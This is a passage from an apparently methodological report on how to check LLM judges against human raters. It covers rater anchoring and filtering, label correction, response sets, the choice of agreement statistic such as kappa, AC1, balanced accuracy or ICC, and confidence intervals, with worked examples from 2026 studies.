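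In a second exercise, Xu and colleagues had an AI coding agent, Codex, sort 3,207 wrong answers by type of error, then ran blind and unblinded checks of its labels. For 200 answers, annotators chose the type without seeing the agent's label, and matched it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, they saw the label and its supporting evidence, and judged the label appropriate 89.0% of the time. The researchers deliberately included borderline cases in the second sample, which should have lowered agreement.

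Anchoring probably explains part of the rise, but the exercise was not a controlled test of it because both the samples and the question differed. An annotator may find a label appropriate even if it would not have been their own first choice. A proper test would have all raters label the same items, show the judge's label to a random half of them, and compare the two halves. It would cost little more than an ordinary validation study.

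Raters can anchor on one another as well as on the judge. In SummEval, the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which each expert saw the others' scores. Some of the rise may have come from experts correcting oversights, and some from experts deferring to one another. Either way, the second-round scores are not independent, so an alpha of 0.71 does not show how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone.

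### Filtering the raters

Researchers who hire raters online usually discard the work of people who appear not to have tried. The rule they use matters because some rules depend on whether a rater agrees with the judge. Researchers can avoid this by rejecting raters who fail questions with known answers or who finish impossibly fast.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots notice needs that users imply but do not state. Its judge, GPT-5.4, graded replies as pass, partial or fail. The researchers recruited human raters through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and required a university degree, English as a first language and a good record on the site. The raters did not know which model had written a reply or how the judge had graded it. The study was careful in most respects, but it excluded raters whose agreement with the judge was below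 0.10 on weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that counts near misses as partial agreement.

This rule is circular, because the study was supposed to test whether people agree with the judge. If a judge graded at random, some raters would by luck match it slightly better than chance and others slightly worse. The rule would keep most of the first group and discard the second, so the study would produce a positive result for a useless judge.

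The exclusion rule did little harm in this case. Harfi and colleagues had set it before collecting any ratings, and it removed one of the 18 raters. They also published the result without the exclusion, and kappa was 0.48 instead of 0.50. When a study discards raters, readers should look for the result with all raters included. If it is missing, they can at least compare the number of people recruited with the number in the analysis.

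Choosing raters because they agree with one another creates a similar problem for inter-rater agreement. The first version of *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users, reported a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more raters) of 0.71 for three "primary" annotators. According to the corrected version, the released data do not reproduce this number, which apparently came from an early draft that used 18 responses and three annotators chosen after excluding a fourth who had agreed with nobody. For all five raters, on the responses they all graded, kappa is 0.31. The raters were also not independent of the author. The error was found only because the labels were public and someone recalculated the statistic.

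The excluded annotator may have been careless, but someone who disagrees with three others may also be the only one who read the instructions closely. Agreement figures cannot distinguish the two. If researchers set the exclusion rule in advance and report results for both the full and the filtered panel, readers can judge the exclusion for themselves.

### Settling disagreements and correcting labels

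Inter-rater agreement has to be calculated from the ratings made before any discussion or vote, because pooled labels hide disagreement. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write programs that search code for bugs, does this well. Three people labelled each of 600 items independently, and the researchers calculated human agreement from the 1,800 original labels before taking the majority. They also reported how many items had a split first vote, meaning that the "human" label was the view of only two of the three people.

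Some labels are wrong, and a judge that gets those items right is marked wrong. Li and colleagues measured this effect in a comparison of GPT-6 with JEV, an inexpensive commercial service that returns a verdict without any explanation. From a subset of 990 benchmark items, they took all 163 on which either judge disagreed with the supplied label, and added 20 others as controls. One team member then relabelled these items without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model made a second pass, but only to flag items for an author to settle.

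The largest correction came in HaluEval, a set of answers labelled as supported by the evidence or hallucinated. Both judges disagreed with the supplied label on 26 of the re-examined answers, and on 24 of those the evidence did not support the label. Across the 240 HaluEval answers in the subset, correcting the labels raised JEV's score from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which moved GPT-6 from slightly behind JEV to ahead of it.

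The labels in JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively right answers, held up much better. The two judges disagreed on 69 items, and the re-examination found GPT-6 right on 57 and JEV right on one, with 11 undecided. GPT-6's lead grew from 14.6 points to 16.0. A judge's low score therefore can't be attributed to label errors without examining the items.

This method probably overstates both judges' corrected accuracy. Apart from the controls, it covers only items where at least one judge disagreed with the human label, so judges that both matched a wrong label would still be scored as correct. Re-examining a random sample of all the items would find errors in both directions, but most of the effort would go on undisputed labels. A compromise is to re-examine every disputed item and a reasonably large random sample of the rest. Twenty controls are too few to estimate how many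 undisputed labels are wrong.

Blinding matters as much for corrections as for the original labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also re-examined labels for hallucination detection, but with a weaker procedure. Two of the study's authors worked independently, but both saw the original label and the explanations of two language models. If they could not agree, a majority vote settled the label, counting their two votes, the original label and the two models' predictions. With a yes-or-no label, the two authors' votes cancel out when they disagree, so the models' predictions decide the label whenever they match. The study then scored those same models against the final labels, so some of their apparent improvement may come from their influence on those labels.

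### Items with more than one reasonable label

Raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A comment such as "nice work, genius" may be an insult or a joke between friends, and the instructions may not cover sarcasm. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two causes, missing context and an incomplete definition of the quality people are rating. Their argument concerns the effects of forced choice, their term for requiring raters in this position to pick a single label.

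Forced choice discards information that no amount of data can restore. Imagine two comments, each rated by 100 people:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 55 people | 45 people | none |
| Comment 2 | 40 people | 30 people | 30 people |

If the 30 undecided people split evenly when forced to choose, both comments receive 55 votes for "toxic" and 45 for "not toxic", so the resulting files are identical. But 70 people think "toxic" is a reasonable label for the second comment, and only 55 think so of the first. A website that removes comments once 60% of raters would accept the label "toxic" should remove only the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' full opinions can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer fits.

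The loss can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. In another invented case, 60 of 100 comments have one reasonable label and 40 have two. When people have to choose one label for each of those 40, they pick "not toxic". Judge A identifies the same reasonable labels as people but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B fails to identify the 40 comments as possible insults, so it also labels them "not toxic".

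Judge B agrees with the people on all 100 comments and judge A on only 60, so a standard validation study would select B. But a website that wants to remove anything people could reasonably find toxic needs A, which flags all 40 doubtful comments, while B would let them all through. Real cases are less extreme, but when people and a judge tend to label doubtful items differently, forced-choice agreement still partly measures that difference in tendency.

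The remedy is to let raters and judges mark every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked labels a response set. For each item, the researchers calculate the share of human raters who accepted each label and the share of the judge's repeated answers that included it. They average the squared differences between these shares. A judge cannot score well by accepting every label, because its error increases on items where people accepted only one.

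Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with eight commercial models as judges. They asked each judge about every item ten times in each format. For each of several agreement measures, they selected the judge that scored best and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter and how well it estimated what share of outputs had some property.

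The judges resolved doubtful items in very different ways. When judges rated a summary as not fluent, the rate at which they would also have accepted the label "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 by one measure. Selecting judges by ordinary measures, such as percent agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, gave worse results than selecting them by response sets, and the gap widened as people were assumed to have more doubts. The worst selections performed about 30% below the best available judge. In the fluency task, using one forced-choice measure led to the selection of GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude Sonnet 3.5, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

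An important weakness of these results is that Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets, because the human datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various rates at which people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, within the range they had measured for the judges. Their toxicity ranking, in which Mistral Small rises from second-last to first, depends on such an assumption. Their model of human choice may also treat raters as more alike than they are. The experiment provides good evidence that forced choice can select the wrong judge, but it does not show how often this happens with real people. The method also does not cover continuous scales, such as scores from 1 to 100.

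The cheapest remedy is to write better instructions before rating starts. In a yes-or-no task, adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable removes the problem. A clearly defined "tie" can do the same for comparisons. Response sets need no extra computing, but raters have to think about each option, so rating may take longer and cost more.

Teams that already have forced-choice labels do not have to start again. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings, in which raters gave both a forced choice and a response set, were enough to estimate how people choose when they are unsure. A judge selected with that estimate did almost as well as one selected with complete response sets. ProactBench's raters earned about £1 an item, so 100 paired ratings at that rate would cost about £100, plus something for the extra question. If a team cannot collect any paired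 ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of human votes with the judge's instead of comparing majority labels.

If the judge gets better instructions, the human raters need them too. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks without seeing the human labels, and a panel of five LLM judges then used the new versions. The judges agreed more with one another but no more with the human raters, who had labeled the data before the rewrite and so had never answered the clarified question.

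## Recomputing the agreement with a suitable statistic

A reader who has the labels can recompute the published figure and then try other statistics on the same data, which may give very different results. For example, a judge that matches its panel on 90 of 100 items can have a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, 0.44 or 0, depending on how the labels are distributed.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

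Percent agreement works for any set of categories, but it does not correct for matches expected by chance. A judge that passed every answer could therefore reach 90% agreement in the earlier example of 200 answers.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if they kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

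Multiplying the two graders' frequencies for each label and adding the products gives the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Each of the three invented judges below grades 100 answers.

| | Half deserve a pass | 90% deserve a pass | Judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel and judge pass | 45 | 85 | 90 |
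| Only the panel passes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Panel and judge fail | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 |

In the middle column, the panel and the judge each pass 90 answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. That judge missed half of the ten failures, while the judge in the last column missed all of them.

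Scott's pi has the same formula as kappa but averages the two graders' label frequencies before calculating chance agreement. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi between versions of *Judging the Judges*. They argue that kappa allows for a difference in leniency between judge and panel, which is part of what a validation study should detect. The two statistics are usually close. If a panel passes 50 answers out of 100 and the judge passes the same 50 plus 20 more, kappa is 0.60 and pi is 0.58.

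Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels given to the same item, and expected disagreement is the average difference between labels drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. For two graders and unordered labels, alpha is almost the same as pi. Alpha also allows more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales, which makes it a good measure of agreement within a human panel. It is harder to justify as a measure of agreement between a panel and a judge. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that alpha treats raters as interchangeable, whereas a validation study treats the people as the standard. They add that chance correction was designed for people's random slips, while a model's errors tend to be systematic.

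### When almost every item has the same label

In real studies, kappa can also be 0 despite near-perfect agreement. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write prediction code and explain it, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each explanation described the code accurately. One of the two researchers labelled 105 responses by hand. The judge matched 102 of these labels, but kappa was 0 because the judge called every explanation accurate, including the three the researcher had labelled inaccurate.

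The kappa of zero is fair in one respect, since the sample contains no evidence that the judge can spot an inaccurate explanation, but three cases are too few to show that it can't. Kappa would have been 0.49 if the judge had caught one of the three, and 0.80 if it had caught two. The same judge matched 43 of 45 labels on another set of responses, chosen because they were unusual or hard to score. Kappa was 0.65 on that set, even though the rate of agreement was slightly lower. Zhang and Coston kept the judge after reading the disagreements as well as the statistics. That seems reasonable, although their main sample provides very little evidence of how the judge handles inaccurate explanations.

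Kappa can even be 0 for an excellent judge. RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, normally puts the better answer first, so the human label is "A" for every pair. Chance agreement equals observed agreement in this case, so kappa is 0 whatever share of the pairs a judge gets right. When Norman and colleagues put the answers in random order, the kappas of their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

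Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some researchers avoid it by using statistics that are less sensitive to uneven labels. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) depends only on observed agreement. With two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two graders' pass rates. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this term cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the labels become more uneven.

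*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) made AC1 its main measure because kappa fell towards zero in groups of items that nearly all had the same label. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for a similar reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. A reasonable argument for leaving it out is that kappa is calculated as if a grader who passes 90 of 100 answers had a 90% chance of passing any answer, but a careful grader may have passed those 90 because they were good.

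However, AC1 and PABAK barely penalise a judge that passes everything. PABAK is 0.80 for all three judges in the table. AC1 is 0.80 for the first, 0.88 for the second and 0.89, the highest, for the judge that passes everything. A study with very uneven labels that reports only raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 gives readers no warning of a useless judge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels of two models, more helpfully reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. It omits kappa where all the labels were the same, because kappa would be zero divided by zero. A high AC1 with a low kappa is a reason to check the counts.

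### Accuracy on each label

The most direct remedy for uneven labels is to report the judge's accuracy on each label separately. Sensitivity is the share of cases of interest, such as failed answers, that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. In the middle column of the table, the judge flags 5 of the 10 failures, a sensitivity of 50%, and passes 85 of the 90 good answers, a specificity of 94%. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 72%. For the judge that passes everything, balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

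Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this statistic for judges that compare how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. Their argument rests on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and always ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. A judge's measured failure rate has two parts, the real failures it catches and the good answers it wrongly fails:

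measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. For the judge in the middle column, J is 0.44. If two models really fail 10% and 30% of the time, the measured rates will be about 10% and 19%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 9.

In one of their examples, two judges graded 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher percent agreement (90% against 85%). Its kappa, calculated from the counts, was also higher (0.42 against 0.38), even though kappa corrects for chance. But the first judge had the higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49), so it would preserve more of any difference in violation rates between models.

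Neither judge is better for every purpose. The one with the higher J wrongly flagged 133 responses and the other 69, which matters if a person has to review every flag. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for percent agreement. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many were much worse than any judge a team would consider, and the advantage may be different among realistic candidates. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct.

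### High agreement with different scores

Percent agreement also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. If a judge grading 100 answers wrongly passes five and wrongly fails five, the errors cancel and the graded model gets the right overall score. If all ten errors are wrong passes, the score is 10 points too high, although agreement is 90% in both cases.

Thakur and colleagues showed in 2024 that the choice of statistic matters a lot, even on an easy task. Thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, marked nine models' answers to 400 quiz questions against reference answers. Human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. Most judges had high percent agreement with the human raters, but only three had a pi above 0.80. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with them well over 80% of the time but had a pi of 0.59. Judges with a pi above 0.80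 gave scores within 5 points of the human scores, while some others with high percent agreement were off by 10 to 20 points.

Their report also states that judges with more than 90% agreement could give scores that are off by more than 10 points. This is impossible on a single model's answers, because the judge's score and the human score can't differ by more than the share of answers they disagree on. The 90% is therefore presumably an average over several models. Readers can use the same arithmetic to check any yes-or-no judge. If it agrees with human raters on 93% of a set of answers, its score for that set can be off by at most 7 points.

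Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw agreement and kappa on a much larger scale in 2026, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They used RewardBench; MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie; and JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively right answers. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, even though the model agreed with people 84.9% of the time. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

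Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench this can't be the whole explanation. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. For 84.9% agreement to give a kappa of 0.51, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which requires a single label to make up at least 69% of the verdicts. But they describe the labels as balanced. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when balanced labels lower it, as the 50% and 82% in the table show.

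The two figures probably differ this much because they cover different items. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Rarely declaring a tie therefore lowers a judge's kappa a lot without lowering its raw figure. The low kappas are still informative, because real comparisons include ties, but subtracting 35 points from an agreement figure is not a valid way to correct it for chance. With two equally common labels, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the share of disagreements, or 10 points at 90% agreement.

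The choice of benchmark also changed the order of the judges. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so a small difference can move a judge several places, and some of these differences may be smaller than the margin of error. On JudgeBench, the same judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure different things, and a judge may be good at predicting which answer people like but poor at finding the correct one.

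### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as being just as different as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as smaller errors:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance, so a two-point error gets four times the penalty of a one-point error.

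Correlations do not detect when a judge is consistently too generous. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rank correlations also have trouble with ties, which are unavoidable on short scales. As Elangovan and colleagues note, if 100 items receive scores from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. A version of Kendall's tau called tau-b adjusts for ties, but researchers dispute how well such adjustments work.

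The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the items and how much from the graders. The version for absolute agreement, which penalises a constant offset, is:

ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(G − E))

Here n is the number of items and k the number of graders. I, G and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance, which measure the variation between items, between graders and left over, respectively. Another version gives the reliability of the graders' average instead of a single grader's scores. It is usually higher, so a paper should state which version it used.

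The next table applies these statistics to the six summaries from the start of the report, whose pooled labels were 4, 2, 3, 1, 3 and 2. The original judge gave 4, 3, 3, 1, 4 and 2. The generous judge scored every summary one point too high.

| Statistic | Original judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 67% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | −0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.71 | 0.25 |
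| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A paper about the generous judge could report agreement anywhere from −0.29 to 1.00 without an arithmetical error. Uneven labels also distort agreement statistics. When two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gave nearly all items the same score, both forms of weighted kappa were misleadingly low, and the Pearson correlation was too, to a lesser extent. The study relied instead on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores. For a count whose values were well spread out, the same statistics ranged from 0.85 to 0.91.

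The scale also affects agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so no scale was finer than another. The ICC between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

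These differences are fairly small, and the best scale varied by benchmark. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench and on 0–100 for STS-B, which tests whether sentences mean the same thing, so the results don't prove that everyone should use 0–5. But agreement does depend on the scale, and a team that validates a judge on one scale should not assume that the agreement figure holds on another.

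The same study shows how strongly the ICC depends on the choice of items. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.91 for STS-B and 0.52 for MT-Bench. Yet the LLM average was closer to the human average on MT-Bench (off by 8.5% of the scale) than on STS-B (off by 10.2%). Like the correlations that Bland and Altman discussed, an ICC falls when the items are all of similar quality, even if the errors are no larger. Pooling very different tasks raises it, which is how the overall ICC could be 0.853 when three benchmarks were below 0.6.

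### What counts as substantial agreement

Many papers describe kappa in words, usually with bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives these as slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, and other researchers draw them elsewhere. A kappa of 0.70 is substantial in *Whose Safety?* but moderate in *AdversaBench* (2026), which reserves "strong" for values above 0.8.

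Labels such as "moderate agreement" also don't account for the consequences of errors. The judge that missed half of the failures has a kappa of 0.44, which counts as moderate. That might be acceptable for sorting film reviews but not for screening medical advice. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in baby teeth, likewise warns that agreement considered good in psychology may be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work.

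Applying the bands to other statistics is worse. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate for AC1, whose values can't be compared with kappa's. The judge that passes everything has an AC1 of 0.89, which the bands would class as almost perfect agreement. A team can do better by deciding in advance which errors it can tolerate. For example, it might require the judge to fail at least 90% of the answers that the panel failed.

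### Choosing a statistic

The right choice depends on the type of label and on what the judge's output will be used for.

| Labels | Intended use | Main statistic | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, both common | Replace human labels | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement and the four counts |
| Two labels, one rare | Catch the rare cases | Sensitivity and specificity | The number of rare cases |
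| Two labels | Compare how often models do something | Balanced accuracy or Youden's J | The rates found by judge and panel |
| Several unordered labels | Replace human labels | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy on each label |
| Better answer or tie | Pick winners | Cohen's kappa, ties included | Percent agreement with and without ties |
| Short ordered scale | Use the scores themselves | Weighted kappa | The weights and the average difference |
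| Continuous scores | Use the scores themselves | ICC for absolute agreement | The average difference |
| Any scores | Put items in order | Spearman or Kendall's tau-b | The share of ties |
| Three or more raters, or missing labels | Measure agreement within the panel | Krippendorff's alpha | Percent agreement |

If the validation set contains only a handful of examples of a rare label, no statistic can make up for the missing evidence. The team needs to find more examples, perhaps by sampling items that are likely to have that label. The team can still calculate sensitivity and specificity from such a sample, provided the added examples are typical of that label. However, percent agreement and kappa will describe the enriched sample, not the mix of items the judge will score in use.

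## Working out the margin of error from the sample size

A recomputed agreement figure describes only the items in the validation set. A different sample from the same source would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different it could plausibly be. If evaluators drew many random samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the figure for the whole pool of items. Even if a paper reports no interval, readers can usually work out a rough one from the agreement figure and the number of items. The interval accounts for chance in which items were sampled, but not for bad labels or for validation items that differ from those the judge will grade in use.

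### Intervals for correlations

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the interval around a high one extends further below it than above it. The Fisher transformation converts the correlation r to a scale on which the margin of error depends only on the number of items, n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

95% interval for z: z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) then converts each end of the interval for z back to a correlation. For a correlation of 0.70 on 50 items, z is 0.867 and the margin is 1.96 / √47 = 0.286, so the interval for z is 0.581 to 1.153. This converts to correlations of about 0.52 to 0.82. With 200 items, the interval is 0.62 to 0.76. Halving the margin takes about four times as many items.

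Many published validations are as small as the first example. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal-court judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 randomly chosen cases. The Spearman correlations between judge and experts ranged from 0.453 for consistency with the facts to 0.770 for consistency of the verdict. Fisher's formula gives intervals of roughly 0.20 to 0.65 and 0.63 to 0.86, though the correct intervals are slightly wider because these are rank correlations. The study describes all its correlations as strong or very strong, but the lowest could easily be weak. It also reports p-values below 0.001, but these are evidence only that the correlations are not zero, which is weak support for replacing experts with the judge.

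### Intervals for percent agreement and kappa

The Wilson interval suits percent agreement. If p is the share of matches and c is 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + c²/2n ± c √(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

For 90 matches out of 100, the Wilson interval is about 83% to 94%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 84% to 96%, which is close enough. But if a judge matches the panel on 20 out of 20 items, the textbook interval is 100% to 100%, while Wilson's is 84% to 100%.

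Very small checks can still reveal a broken judge. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used ten hand-checked cases for each of three judges. One judge matched the human label on 7 of 10, which gives a Wilson interval of 40% to 89%. The researchers chose three borderline cases for each set of ten, so the 70% does not describe agreement on typical cases. They present the check as a way to detect substantial miscalibration, which is about all ten cases allow, and not as a way to set a tight limit on the error rate.

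Kappa's margin of error depends on the mix of labels as well as the number of items. The standard large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.68 to 0.92 for the earlier judge with evenly split labels and a kappa of 0.80. The interval for the judge with a kappa of 0.44 is 0.16 to 0.73, more than twice as wide, because that kappa depends heavily on the ten answers that its panel failed.

Comparing two judges requires an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Suppose two judges grade the same 200 items, and the first matches the panel on 180 and the second on 170. Their separate intervals, 85% to 93% and 79% to 89%, overlap. But if both match on 168 items, only the first on 12 and only the second on 2, the interval for the difference is about 1 to 9 points in favour of the first. *How to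 Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends such paired comparisons because they cancel the noise from some items being harder than others.

### Bootstrap intervals

Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha have no simple formula for an interval, but a bootstrap works for almost any statistic. It draws items at random from the validation set, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the statistic on the new sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of results is the interval. The method assumes that the validation set represents all possible items, which a small set may not.

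*The Granularity Gap* compared its judge with a human consensus on 73 responses. People had labelled nine of them sycophantic, and the judge caught six of the nine with no false alarms. The bootstrap interval for kappa was 0.42 to 1.00. The upper limit would mean perfect agreement, which the judge's three misses rule out. It reached 1.00 because about 5% of resamples leave out all three misses by chance. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants, people labelled 458 items and both labels were common. The interval for kappa was narrower, at 0.57 to 0.69.

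A bootstrap interval can also be far too narrow. For Zhang and Coston's judge, which called every explanation accurate, kappa would be 0 in every resample where it can be calculated, so the interval would have no width. The Wilson interval for the judge's sensitivity is more realistic. The judge caught none of the three inaccurate explanations, which gives an interval from 0% to 56%.

After testing interval methods in extensive simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses another method, which depends on the type of data and the sample size, and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Above 100 items a bootstrap is usually reasonable, but the Zhang and Coston example is a reason to count the cases of the rarest label first.

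### Samples that are smaller than they look

The formulas so far assume that every item is separate evidence. Items that share an article, a prompt or a task often are not, because whatever confuses the judge about one may confuse it about the others. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ measures how much the judge's matches and misses cluster within groups, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (each group is all matches or all misses). SummEval's 1,600 summaries come in groups of 16, one group for each article. If ρ is 0.1, they give the same margin of error as 640 independent summaries, and if it is 0.3, the same as about 290.

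*PPTBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild visual material as editable slides, validated its judge on 200 cases, with four outputs from each of 50 tasks. The study calculated a Wilson interval as if all 200 cases were independent. If agreement were 90%, that interval would be 85% to 93%. With a within-task correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective sample would be 80 and the interval 81% to 95%. The right value of ρ may be much lower, but anyone with the labels and task number for each case can estimate it.

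The easiest remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups instead of single items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used one for its validity scores. Several rubric checks belonged to the same submission, so it resampled the 135 submissions rather than the individual checks.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026) shows the risk of ignoring clustering. Ni wanted to let a judge decide cases alone as long as its error rate stayed below a set limit. The results were clustered because many agents had attempted the same tasks. A method that ignored this could let the judge decide 98% of cases, but the error rate then exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamples of the tasks. A task-level bootstrap remained valid in every setting Ni tested. With a 10% limit, it let one small, specially trained judge decide 30% to 59%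 of cases on two sets of agent tasks.

Adding raters does not increase the number of items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of people each labelled a different set of 30 responses, with both members labelling the whole set. This gave 180 comparisons between a person and the judge, but only 90 responses and 90 judge verdicts. A second label for a response reduces the noise in the human standard, but it is worth less than a label for a new response. Resampling items to calculate an interval also keeps the raters fixed, so the interval leaves out how much the figure would change with other raters, which can be considerable.

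Margins are much wider for subgroups. If 200 items fall into ten categories of 20, a judge that matches people on 18 items in one category has an agreement rate of 90%, with an interval of 70% to 97%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) had 200 human-labelled responses and says that most of its categories contained too few for reliable figures. SciIntBench avoided this by labelling 200 responses per prompt framing. Rare labels have the same problem. The judge that caught six of nine sycophantic responses has a sensitivity of 67%, with an interval of 35% to 88%.

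A subgroup with few human labels can also widen the margin of error for the overall result. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared two sets of answers to 179 questions. The judge found no difference on 88 of the questions, and experts labelled only two of those 88. The judge's ratings alone gave an estimated improvement of 10.0 points, while the estimate that also used the expert labels was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +33.0.

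### The error in the human baseline

Papers often defend a modest level of agreement between the judge and human raters by noting that the raters agree with each other no better. The figure for agreement between raters also has a margin of error, and it is often based on fewer items than the judge's figure.

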